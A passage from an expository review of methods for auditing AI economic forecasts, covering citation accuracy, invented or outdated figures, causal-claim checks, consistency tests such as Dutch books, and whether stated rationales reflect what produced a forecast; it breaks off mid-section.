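The closest evidence on economic forecasting comes from forecasts for individual companies. Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, examined reports by four "deep research" agents, which search many pages and then write a long text with citations. The reports covered 25 large US companies in the first two quarters of fiscal 2025 and included forecasts of revenue and profit. GPT-5 split each report into claims, and other OpenAI models compared the claims with the cited pages. The results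 for reports modelled on one research firm's format were:

| Agent | Numerical claims supported | Other claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| Perplexity | 73.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Grok | 50.2% | 61.9% |

Claims with numbers did worse for all four agents, which matters for economic forecasts because their reasons consist largely of numbers. Writing quality was also a poor guide to whether citations supported the claims. GPT-5 graded Gemini's reports highest among the agents for depth, coherence and similar qualities, but Gemini's citations supported fewer claims than OpenAI's or Perplexity's. Haque and colleagues note that they did not test research on the wider economy.

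Audits of general research reports have found similar or worse results. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, according to a model judge that the team had calibrated against human reviews. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) reported citation accuracy of 40% to 80% for AI search and research systems.

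Some of the failures that Onweller and colleagues counted may come from their strict method, which applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. The method is less likely to explain their other main result, which compares each model with itself. When they raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. A longer list of sources is therefore a poor reason to trust a forecast's figures.

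None of these percentages applies directly to GPT-5's nowcasts. Official statistical pages present a few figures in a standard form, which may be easier to report correctly than a company's finances. But the pages often show monthly, quarterly and annual rates side by side, which makes it easy to take the wrong one.

An unsupported claim can still be true. A model might state last month's unemployment rate correctly but cite a page that doesn't mention it. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a set of tests for financial agents, therefore gives each claim two verdicts. The first is whether the material the agent retrieved supports the claim, and the model's own reasoning does not count as support. The second is whether the claim agrees with reliable sources, including ones the agent did not retrieve. If the auditor finds no evidence either way, the second verdict is "unresolved" instead of "contradicted".

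This would be a useful way to check the starting level in the GDP example, $24,066.0 billion, because the official table shows only that the figure doesn't match. If the figure appeared in GPT-5's search results, the model had copied an outdated or mislabelled number, and better sources might solve the problem. If it didn't, the model had probably misremembered or invented it.

### Invented, outdated and missing figures

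Invented figures get the most attention, and they occur in financial forecasts. For *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) ran live tests in which they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity for monthly forecasts of 35 Spanish shares from April 2025 to January 2026. The chatbots repeatedly used invented or outdated information, misunderstood financial concepts and carried errors from one step to the next. In one version of the test, a person reviewed the answers and had the chatbot correct such errors before it gave its final scores.

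Outdated and missing information may do more damage to forecasts, however. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) examined the 100 worst errors that a version of GPT-4o made when forecasting whether company mergers would go through. GPT-5 assigned each error a main cause. It attributed 60 to missing, outdated or incorrect information in the prompt, 20 to evidence that GPT-4o had underweighted, 17 to a badly chosen probability, three to unforeseeable shocks and none to invented facts.

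The model in that study worked from information in its prompt, so it may have been less likely to invent facts than a chatbot that has to find its own information. The classification also depends on GPT-5's judgement. Still, the result points to a gap in every check described so far, because they all start from what the rationale contains. GPT-5 could forecast June's inflation without mentioning a rise in petrol prices that was public the day before, and every figure and citation in its rationale could still be correct. To catch the omission, the auditor needs a separate list of the data that were available when the model made its forecast.

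## Are the causal claims about the economy sound?

A rationale can have the right figures and arithmetic and still be wrong about how the economy works. In the GDP example, GPT-5 cut its forecast because of weak industrial production and high inflation. Official tables can show whether production was weak and inflation was high, but not whether the two would slow growth enough to justify a cut of $329 billion.

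### The parts of a causal claim

Causal claims are easier to check in pieces. Suppose a rationale says that a 10% rise in petrol prices will add half a point to wage growth by the autumn because unemployment is low, and that the same thing happened in 2022. This invented claim has five parts:

| Part | In this claim | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Wages grow faster | Whether wages sped up after past rises in petrol prices |
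| Size | Half a point | Whether published estimates are anywhere near half a point |
| Timing | By the autumn | Whether enough workers renegotiate their pay before then |
| Conditions | Unemployment is low | Whether it is low, and whether the effect depends on it |
| Evidence | It happened in 2022 | Whether wages sped up in 2022, and whether petrol was the reason |

Each part of a causal claim can be wrong on its own. Petrol prices might well push up wages, but only by a tenth of a point, or not until next spring. Many rationales also leave parts out. GPT-5's short nowcasting rationales had little room for more than the direction. A direction alone is a weak claim, because a coin toss between "up" and "down" would often be right. If a rationale gives no size, the auditor can sometimes work it out from the forecast, as with the $329 billion.

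### A size check on petrol

The easiest size to check is the direct effect of one price on overall inflation, because it depends on arithmetic and not on economic theory. Petrol (gasoline in US statistics) makes up about 2.9% of the US consumer price index, so a 10% rise in its price adds

0.029 × 10 = 0.29

or about 0.3 percentage points. A rationale that puts the effect at a full point has the right direction but is more than three times too high. To defend it, the model would need to point to something else, such as higher delivery costs and air fares, which usually take longer to appear. In March 2026, US petrol prices rose 21.2% in a single month. The same calculation gives 0.6 points, or about two-thirds of that month's 0.9% rise in consumer prices.

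Zhao and colleagues worked backwards from a change in GPT-5's nowcast to the change in petrol inflation that could explain it. Over a few hours on 8 April 2026, two days before the release of March's inflation figure, GPT-5 raised its nowcast of annual inflation from about 2.7% to about 3%. During those hours, the US government reported an unexpectedly large fall in petrol stocks and the Federal Reserve published minutes warning of higher inflation. If all 0.3 points came from petrol, GPT-5 must have raised its estimate of petrol's annual inflation rate by 0.3 ÷ 0.0289, or 10.4 points. The actual rate was 18.9%, which the team considered the same order of magnitude.

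So the size of the revision was plausible, but this does not show that GPT-5 reasoned this way. The 10.4 points are a change in an estimate and the 18.9% is a rate, so comparing them properly would require GPT-5's earlier estimate for petrol, which the team does not report. The news about petrol stocks was also minor. They fell by 1.589 million barrels when analysts had expected a fall of 1.4 million, in a country that normally holds more than 200 million. That seems too small a surprise to add ten points to an estimate of petrol inflation. GPT-5 may instead have reacted to the Fed's minutes or found March's pump prices, which were already public.

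The other three agents could have found the same news, but their final nowcasts differed. Inflation came in at 3.3%, matching GPT-5's last nowcast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished at 3.42%, Qwen3-235B at 3.2% and Qwen3-80B at 2.7%. Qwen3-80B's nowcast had barely moved all week and stayed close to core inflation, which was 2.6%. It missed by 0.6 points, roughly what petrol contributed to annual inflation, so the model may have ignored petrol altogether. This is also a guess, based on the size of the miss, because Zhao and colleagues did not record what each agent searched for.

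### Do the errors lean towards one side of economic debates?

Few causal claims reduce to an index weight. To test the others, an auditor needs effects whose direction researchers have already measured. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses effects from empirical studies in leading economics and finance journals. Each of its 10,490 items describes a cause, an outcome and the setting. From this description, the models had to predict whether the study found an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or a mixed effect.

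The team was mainly interested in effects whose direction people predict differently depending on their politics. For example, supporters of free markets tend to expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment, while supporters of government intervention tend to expect little or no job loss. Four language models read each item without its result and predicted which direction each side would expect. The predicted directions differed on 1,056 items, about a tenth of the total. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications and accepted about 94% and 98% of them.

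The published result matched the intervention side's expectation for 507 of the contested items, the market side's for 371 and neither for 178. Lee and colleagues then tested 20 models. Thirteen were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and seven were open Llama and Qwen models. Their average error rates were:

| Type of effect | Closed models | Open models |
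|---|---|---|
| Not contested | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Contested | 39.2% | 48.3% |
| Contested, result fits the intervention side | 27.5% | 33.9% |
| Contested, result fits the market side | 35.9% | 48.1% |

Seventeen of the 20 models made more errors when the result fitted the market side. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The gap was largest for health care (20 points) and only 1 point for trade. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

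Part of this gap comes from the mix of questions, so it is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Suppose a model gives the intervention side's answer 507 times, which is the correct number, and the market side's answer 371 times. If it is right about 380 of the 507 intervention results, its other 127 intervention answers must fall on market results, so it gets 244 of those 371 right. It then scores 75% on intervention results and 66% on market results, even though it makes 127 errors in each direction.

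The direction of the errors is therefore a better measure of bias, and it shows a smaller bias. For every 100 errors, the closed models made about two more that favoured the intervention side than the market side, and the open models made about seven more. Individual models ranged from 17 more for Qwen 3-8B to ten fewer for Claude Opus 4.6.

Lee and colleagues also compared equal numbers of intervention and market results, matched for topic and difficulty. The accuracy gap was still 9.5 points, and the errors of 18 models leaned towards intervention. So most of the models give the intervention side's answer more often than an even mix would justify. But among the contested items where one side was right, 57.7% of the published results favoured intervention, as did 59.5% of the models' answers that matched either side. When a model is uncertain about an effect, the most common research finding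 might be a reasonable answer.

The 178 results that matched neither side may be more worrying, because the published averages imply that the closed models got only about a fifth of them right. In many of these cases the study presumably found no significant effect or a mixed one, which suggests that models predict a clear effect too often. A model that makes the same mistake in a forecast would raise or lower its estimate because of a factor that has little or no influence on the outcome.

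None of this measures forecasting directly. The team scored the predicted direction, not the explanation, and some models may have memorized the studies. The three exceptions were among the newer models tested, so the lean may be smaller in current models.

Earlier models struggled with much simpler questions. In *EconNLI*, Guo and Yang (2024) took causal statements from Wikipedia articles on economics and finance and asked models whether one event would cause another. Open models such as Llama 2 did little better than guessing unless the researchers trained them for the task, and GPT-4 also performed unsatisfactorily. ChatGPT, for instance, failed to infer that money buys more when there is less of it per person.

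### Inferring a model's economics from its answers

Another kind of audit examines only the model's estimates, so a fluent explanation can't hide a mistake. The auditor describes a hypothetical economy, asks for an estimate, changes one condition and asks again. After enough repetitions, the answers show which conditions affect the model's estimates, in which direction and by how much.

Czasonis, Song and Turkington (2024), in *The Economic Logic of Large Language Models*, described economies using five conditions: interest rates, inflation, government spending, share returns and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Each could be low, medium or high, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. For each combination, they asked Mistral 7b, a small model from 2023, whether the economy was growing or shrinking at the time. They asked ten times and averaged the answers, scored from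 −1 (shrinking) to +1 (growing).

To isolate the effect of inflation, they held it at one level and averaged the answers over the combinations of other conditions that had occurred in US data since 1955. The average was 0.4 with low inflation, 0.2 with medium inflation and −0.6 with high inflation. For share returns, the average rose from −0.8 when returns were low to 0.6 when they were high. They then looked for pairs of conditions that mattered more together than separately. When inflation was high and share returns were middling, the answer was 0.54 lower than the two separate effects implied.

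Czasonis and colleagues describe much of this logic as intuitive. They also report that Mistral, when given the actual conditions in US quarters from 1980 to early 2024, was right 72% of the time, compared with 68% and 67% for two statistical models. All three authors work for State Street, a financial firm that provides research to investors. The firm's client summary, *The Economic Logic of Large Language Models* (2026), repeats the favourable verdict and carries a notice that it is for marketing purposes.

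The accuracy result is much less impressive when compared with always answering "growing", which would have been right 88% of the time. According to the quarterly results in the 2024 paper, US GDP grew in 152 of the 172 quarters for which Mistral gave a clear answer. It grew in 40 of the 52 quarters for which Mistral answered "shrinking".

Mistral's answers contained some information, since the economy grew in 93% of the quarters it called "growing" and 77% of those it called "shrinking". But the statistical models were a weak comparison, because the researchers made them answer "shrinking" as often as Mistral did.

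The inferred relationships are also hard to grade as causal claims, because the prompt was about what growth accompanies high inflation, not what would happen to growth if inflation rose.

Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, had a firmer standard for comparison, because the UK's statistical office publishes the weight of each group of prices in its index. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model whose training data ended before the 2022 surge in inflation. They told it to answer as a respondent in the Bank of England's household survey and gave it recent inflation rates for food, restaurants, energy and everything else. They then asked it to say how much prices had changed over the past year, without explaining its answer.

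By varying one rate at a time, they measured how far the answer moved when a group's inflation rate rose by one point. Over the ranges where GPT-3.5's answers changed steadily, the results were:

| Price group | Correct effect (index weight) | Effect on GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Energy | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Everything else | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.60 |

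GPT-3.5 reacted about four times too strongly to food and restaurant prices and three and a half times too strongly to energy prices. If every price rises one point faster, inflation must be one point higher, but GPT-3.5's reactions add up to 1.6 points.

Two other results point to the same problem. GPT-3.5's answer hardly changed when inflation in "everything else" varied between 0% and 2%, although this group makes up nearly four-fifths of the index and its long-run average inflation was 1.7%. The effect of energy prices also depended on other prices. Energy inflation of 88% added 1.7 points when the other rates were at their long-run averages, but 2.8 points when the researchers averaged over different combinations of those rates. In the real index, the groups' contributions roughly sum to the total, so energy's effect should be about the same either way. Anesti and colleagues concluded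 that GPT-3.5 has no consistent model of consumer price inflation.

Another possible explanation for GPT-3.5's overreaction to food prices is that the prompt told it to act as a member of the public, and it exaggerated the public's own overreaction. In the Bank's real survey, a one-point rise in food and restaurant inflation went with a rise of about 0.3 points in the average answer, nearly twice the correct effect. Role-play is a less convincing explanation for GPT-3.5's failure to react to most other prices.

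This is one old model in one role, so the results are weak evidence about current forecasting models. But an auditor could easily run the same test on them. If a model's US inflation forecast rises by one percentage point when the prompt raises petrol inflation by ten, the model is treating petrol as 10% of the index, even if its rationale gives a different weight.

### Agreement with economists

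If there is no official weight or published estimate, an auditor can compare the model's judgement with experts'. Ganum and Atashbar (2026) did this at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* Macrofinancial issues involve links between the financial system and the wider economy. For example, bank losses can reduce lending and slow growth, which then causes more bank losses.

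The researchers gave several OpenAI models 543 IMF country reports published between 2016 and 2024, excluding the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. The models rated each report from 1 to 4 on its analysis of these links, its treatment of risks and the connection between those risks and its policy advice. They also answered 40 yes-or-no questions about each report's contents. IMF economists had filled in the same questionnaire, though their yes-or-no answers were available only from 2022.

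On the 2024 reports, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5 gave the same yes-or-no answers as the economists 76% to 81% of the time. On 71% to 75% of the reports, these models and the economists either both gave a rating of at least 3 or both gave one below 3, compared with 59% for the older GPT-4o. The overall ratings were identical for at most about 5% of the reports, but o1 came within half a point of the economists on 70% of them and GPT-4.1 on 74%.

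The models also rated some reports too highly. The o1 model often identified more than 90% of the reports that the economists rated highly, but the economists gave low ratings to about 29% of the 2024 reports that o1 rated highly. GPT-4o sometimes marked a report as covering climate-related financial risks when it only mentioned that the country was vulnerable to climate change. Ganum and Atashbar suggest that models may give a report credit for mentioning a topic without fully assessing how deeply it discusses it.

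These percentages measure agreement with IMF economists, not whether any causal claim is true. They are most useful as a warning about model judges. A judge that credits an IMF report for mentioning bank losses may also credit a forecast rationale that mentions them without explaining how they would affect growth. Ganum and Atashbar recommend using the models to assist economists, not to replace their judgement.

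### Choosing a defensible answer key

An auditor needs an answer key to mark a causal claim wrong, and economists disagree about many of the answers. For example, the correct answer in EconNLI's test set is that minimum wages above the market level increase unemployment. Lee and colleagues cite the effect of a minimum-wage rise on employment as a contested question, and their answer to any such question depends on what a particular study found in a particular place. A model that predicts no job losses could therefore fail one test and pass the other with the same answer.

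Official index weights are the safest answer key for causal claims, but they cover few of them. Textbook theory covers many more, though often under simplified conditions that may not hold in the economy the model is forecasting.

Published studies deal with real conditions, but a result from one country and decade may not apply to another. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that journals may be more likely to publish some results than others. If studies that favour intervention are easier to publish, an answer key based on journals will contain too many of them, and a model's correct answer could be marked wrong.

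Experts can judge claims that no study has tested, and panels of academic economists show how much disagreement there is.

The auditor can partly address this by adding a "disputed" category and deciding in advance which effects belong in it. Suppose an audit covers 200 causal claims, of which 120 agree with the evidence, 20 contradict it and 60 are disputed. The error rate is 10% if the disputed claims count as correct, 14% if the auditor leaves them out and 40% if they count as wrong. Publishing all three figures shows readers how much the result depends on how the disputed claims are scored.

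A claim about a disputed question can still be unsound. Suppose credible estimates of the effect of a minimum-wage rise range from no job losses to a loss of 1% of the jobs affected. If a model's rationale includes a predicted loss of 5%, that figure is too high for either side of the debate. A predicted loss of 1% is within the range, but it would be wrong to claim that economists agree on it.

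## Are the forecasts and the reasons logically consistent?

An auditor can avoid some disputes about the right answer by comparing a model's answers with one another. A *consistency check* asks a model two or more related questions and tests whether the answers can all be right at once. It needs no answer key, so an auditor can run it on the day of the forecast even if the outcome is years away.

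### Inflation above 3% and above 3.5%

Suppose a model gets two questions about December's annual inflation rate in separate chats and gives these invented answers:

> Above 3%: 35%. Petrol prices have fallen since the summer and rents are rising more slowly, so inflation will probably stay below 3%.

> There is a 40% chance of a figure above 3.5%. Tariffs are still pushing up shop prices and wages are growing by 4%, so a further rise is a serious possibility.

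Each rationale is plausible. But any rate above 3.5% is also above 3%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Together, the answers imply a probability of −5% that inflation is between 3% and 3.5%.

Anyone who could bet against the model at its own prices would profit whatever happened. They would buy a contract from the model for 35 cents that pays $1 if inflation exceeds 3%, and sell it one for 40 cents that pays $1 if inflation exceeds 3.5%. That leaves them 5 cents ahead, and if inflation exceeds 3.5%, the dollar they collect on the first contract covers the dollar they owe on the second. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book.

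Failing the check proves that at least one of the probabilities is wrong, but not which one. Every fact in both rationales may still be true, because each rationale may leave out the evidence in the other. Passing the check doesn't prove much either, because a model that answers 50% to every question about a threshold will never get the order wrong.

Small contradictions can also be noise, since a model may give 48% one time and 50% the next. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much a bettor could be sure of winning from contradictory forecasts. It counts a failure only if the contradiction is at least as bad as giving 50% and 60% to two events when exactly one of them must happen. The inflation example scores about 0.003 on this scale, below the threshold of 0.01, so it would pass.

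An auditor can check whether the five-point contradiction is real by repeating the questions. If the model's answers to each question have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of about 7, so a five-point contradiction could easily be noise. With 25 answers to each question, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 1.4 points, and the contradiction would be hard to dismiss.

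Models' forecasts can be much more consistent when the models can see their earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models on questions about future political, economic and other events. It checked whether the probabilities for different thresholds were in the right order, whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to 100%, and whether a reworded question got the same answer. When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they were asked in one chat, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and one open model, Gemma 4, failed in just one of 30 scenarios.

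This probably explains why most models did very well on similar checks in Prophet Arena, where Yang and colleagues looked at the probabilities a model gave to the different outcomes of one event. A model that has just written 35% can easily make its next answer lower. Asking the questions in separate chats is a harder test, and a more realistic one if different people in a bank or ministry ask them.

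People make these mistakes too. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a market on January rainfall in Dallas in which the price for more than three inches was higher than the price for more than two. A language model identified the contradiction and gave the market prices less weight.

### Growth, prices and looser regularities

Economic forecasts also have to obey accounting rules. Nominal GDP growth measures the change in the money value of what a country produces. It combines real growth, the change in the quantity produced, with the change in prices:

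nominal growth ≈ real growth + change in prices

Suppose a model forecasts real growth of 2.5%, price growth of 3.0% and nominal growth of 4.0% for the same year. It attributes the real growth to strong investment, the price growth to tariffs and the nominal growth to cautious consumers. The first two forecasts imply nominal growth of about 5.5%, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than the model's third forecast. This inconsistency would matter to a finance ministry because tax revenue depends largely on nominal GDP.

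The exact rule multiplies the growth factors instead of adding the growth rates. Here it gives 1.025 × 1.03 = 1.056, or 5.6%, so the approximation is off by only 0.1 points. With price growth of 50% and real growth of 5%, the approximation would be off by 2.5 points, and the auditor should use the exact rule.

The auditor also has to check that the rule applies to the three forecasts. It holds for the GDP deflator, the price index that covers all of GDP. Consumer-price inflation can differ from the deflator because consumers buy imports and don't buy factories. A small gap may also be harmless if the forecasts are medians, which don't have to add up exactly. Even the consensus can break the rule slightly, because the median forecaster for real growth may not be the median forecaster for prices.

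GPT-5's GDP nowcast, which differed from the model's own calculation, broke a similar rule within a single rationale. The text described growth, but the number implied a fall.

Other well-known relationships in economics are only tendencies. Under Okun's law, unemployment tends to fall when the economy grows quickly. A forecast of 3% growth with rising unemployment goes against this tendency, but both parts could be right if productivity jumps or many more people start looking for work. The Phillips curve, which links low unemployment to high inflation, is looser still. *SimCity* (2025), a paper on simulating an urban economy, cites recent research that finds the link to be small and weaker than it was a few decades ago.

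Auditors should flag each departure from Okun's law and check whether the rationale explains it. Counting every departure as an error would penalize models for predicting unusual years, when forecasts are often most useful. If a model predicts 3% growth and rising unemployment and its rationale doesn't mention productivity or the labour force, the rationale is incomplete, but the forecast may still be right.

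### Using the reasons to settle contradictions

Finding a contradiction is much easier than fixing it. In the inflation example, the smallest change that restores the order is to set both probabilities to 37.5%. But that gives inflation between 3% and 3.5% zero probability, which is implausible. If the true probabilities were 35% and 25%, the change would also make the one correct forecast wrong. Paleka and colleagues adjusted 2024 models' answers to related questions to make them more consistent, but the forecasts did not become more accurate.

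Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use the reasons to decide which number should move. The team, from MIT and the investment firm Bridgewater, took yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and on public data, including economic statistics. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote several related questions for each one:

- the opposite of the original question
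- for some questions, alternatives that together with the original cover every possible outcome once
- a chain of stricter and looser versions, such as inflation above 2.5%, 3% and 3.5%

Clusters averaged about seven questions. GPT-5.1 then searched the web and answered each question separately, giving a probability, a short explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties. Yuan and colleagues call these explanations and reasons "reasoning traces", but GPT-5.1 wrote them to accompany the answer, so they are closer to a rationale.

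Finally, a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read all the questions, probabilities and reasons in a cluster and produced a new probability for each question. The team had trained it to give forecasts that were accurate, consistent and fairly close to GPT-5.1's, with about equal weight on each goal.

They tested the method on 1,587 questions from May to July 2026. GPT-5.1's original answers were surprisingly inconsistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite typically missed 100% by about 22 points (the square root of the average squared error), and the method cut this to about 7. The Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. The team also ran versions with parts missing and some simpler alternatives (negative numbers are improvements):

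| Method | Brier score | Sums that should be 100% | Order of thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Without training for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| With ten answers to the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
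| GPT-5.1 told to obey the rules, without the reasons | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Without the reasons, the forecasts became almost as consistent as with the full method, but most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. GPT-5.1's explanations evidently contained useful information that its probabilities did not fully reflect.

It is less clear whether consistency improved accuracy. The version without consistency training had about the same Brier score as the full method, and so did the version that never saw a related question. Accuracy most likely improved because a trained model read several explanations instead of one, and consistency was probably a largely separate benefit.

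The method also creates a problem for auditors, because Qwen returns only a probability. If it lowers a forecast from 40% to 28%, the new forecast may well be better, but GPT-5.1's rationale still supports 40% and nothing explains the change. The method handles only strict rules, and Yuan and colleagues leave looser relationships to future work.

### Does the explanation match the answer?

A model can also contradict itself within one answer by choosing a cautious option and then arguing for a bolder one. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) looked for such contradictions. They compared 15 models, from older ones such as GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with panels of leading academic economists. Their data contain 45,983 expert responses to 885 economic propositions from 2011 to early 2026.

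The study mostly covers opinions about policy and how the economy works, not forecasts. These opinions usually can't be scored against an outcome, so the study counts the option most experts chose as correct. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about forecasting.

Each model chose one of five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", explained its choice in one or two sentences and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. To recover a position from the explanation, Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a typical justification for each of the five options. Another program turned all the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how similar the model's explanation was to each justification. The share given to option *k* was

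share of *k* = exp(similarity to *k* / 0.01) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all five options

Suppose an explanation has a similarity of 0.80 to the justification for "agree", 0.79 to the one for "strongly agree" and 0.75 or less to the others. "Agree" then gets about 73% of the weight and "strongly agree" about 27%. The recovered position is the weighted average, about 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, although the model chose "agree", which is 4.

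On average, the recovered position differed from the chosen option by 0.6 to 0.9 points, depending on the model. The models chose "strongly agree" 0.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the experts, but the models' explanations gave that option an average share of 22.3%. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' reasoning expresses stronger views than their answers do, probably because developers train them to sound neutral.

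The measurement may explain much of this. The average shares for the five options were 14%, 21%, 19%, 24% and 22%, close to the 20% each that a method would produce if it couldn't distinguish the options. The method does distinguish them to some extent, because the recovered positions correlate with the experts' average views. But "agree" and "strongly agree" often have the same justification, and the formula turns a 0.01 difference in similarity into a ratio of nearly three to one. Gürdal and Torul also acknowledge that Claude, which wrote the justifications, was one of the models tested.

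The findings on stated confidence rely less on this method. The models' average confidence was 7.5 out of 10 and the experts' was 5.8. Reading these ratings as percentages, every model was more confident than its match rate justified:

| | Average confidence | Matched the most common expert answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 61% |
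| Grok 4.1 | 84% | 45% |
| Individual experts | 58% | 52% |

Thirteen of the 15 models did better than the experts on the study's main measure of calibration. That comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because an economist who is sure of a minority view may be right.

For 12 of the 15 models, confidence had no significant relationship with how widely the recovered position was spread over the five options, and for the other three the relationship was very weak. This is a good reason not to treat a confidence of "8 out of 10" as a summary of the doubts in a rationale, but it doesn't prove that confidence is unrelated to the reasoning, because the spread is only a rough measure of doubt. Most of the models ran without their extended reasoning modes and might do better with them.

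### Conditional and causal forecasts

Some contradictions arise because a model's number and its rationale are answers to different questions. A *conditional forecast* is the chance of an outcome if some event happens. A *causal forecast* is a prediction of what the outcome would be if somebody made the event happen, with everything before it unchanged.

Take the question of how likely high unemployment is next year if the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates this spring. The Fed often cuts rates because the economy is weak, so a cut is bad news about the economy even if it helps. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and unemployment is high in 32 of them:

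| | Fed cuts rates | Fed does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| Weak economy | 15 of 30 | 6 of 10 |
| Strong economy | 1 of 10 | 10 of 50 |
| All futures | 16 of 40 (40%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

The correct conditional forecast of high unemployment is 40% with a cut and 27% without one, even though a cut lowers the chance of high unemployment by 10 points in both kinds of economy. If the Fed cut rates in all 100 futures, the chance would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. If it never cut, the chance would be 36%. A reader who took the conditional forecast as policy advice would wrongly conclude that cuts cause unemployment.

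It is easy to confuse causal and conditional forecasts when writing a rationale, because both questions can begin with the same "if" and the most natural reasons are causal. "Lower rates will encourage firms to hire" is a good reason for the causal forecast, but it doesn't support the conditional forecast of 40%, which needs an explanation of why the Fed would be cutting rates.

Conditional forecasts can be checked against the overall forecast, which should equal their average, weighted by the probability of each branch. Here that is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 27%, or about 32%, so an overall forecast of 45% would be inconsistent. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation of a commercial forecasting service, explains that its system forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent. This helps, but two consistent conditional forecasts can still misrepresent cause and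 effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies human and AI forecasters, has tested models on conditional questions. Alexander (2026) talked to people there and reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, models had done significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. These experts expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

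The institute's newer work uses simulations, because a computer can replay the same situation many times. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) ran eight games of Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilizations, up to turn 60 and then continued each one 1,000 times from that point. It asked 24 models for a probability, revealed a fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization had lost three cities, and asked again. When the fact really mattered, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often changed them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

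Most of the remaining error probably came from the first forecast. After being given the fact, the models had an average squared error of 0.119. A forecaster who knew the true starting probability and ignored the fact would have scored 0.015. So these results don't show that conditional reasoning was the main weakness. Most models also ran at their lowest available reasoning setting, which may have understated their ability.

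For causal questions, the team used a simulated epidemic and told the models that part of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat a benchmark that ignored the vaccine. The first version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a smaller pilot with Freeciv, in which a civilization received extra gold or a new form of government. All nine models forecast the altered game better when they knew about the change.

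These results are encouraging, but in both tests the change came from outside the system being forecast. The vaccine's arrival, for example, did not depend on how bad the epidemic was. But the Fed often cuts rates because the economy is getting worse, so a model could do well on these tests and still confuse the effect of a rate cut with the reasons for it. To detect that mistake, researchers would have to ask both the conditional and the causal question about the same event in the same simulated world.

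Nobody can rerun the real economy with and without a rate cut. Alexander describes a partial solution, which is to ask the model for many conditional forecasts that differ in only one respect, such as a weak economy with a cut and a weak economy without one. In the table above, this comparison would show that cuts help. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works. The method could still mislead if the model left out something that affects both the Fed's decision and unemployment.

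## Does the stated reasoning show what produced the forecast?

Unlike the economy, a language model can be rerun with one fact removed from its prompt, so an auditor can test whether its stated reasoning is faithful. Reading the reasoning is not enough, because a model that copied 3.2% from a news site can still write out the petrol calculation, as easily in a full reasoning trace as in a short rationale.

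Asking the model what mattered doesn't solve the problem either. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether models could name a change to the input that would alter their answer. They tended to name changes so large that the answer was bound to flip, which reveals little about what produced the original answer. Smaller changes were less likely to alter the answer. For similar reasons, *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (2026) ignores models' explanations and measures only how the output responds when the input changes.

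### What a changed forecast can reveal

An ablation that removes the petrol figure has four possible results:

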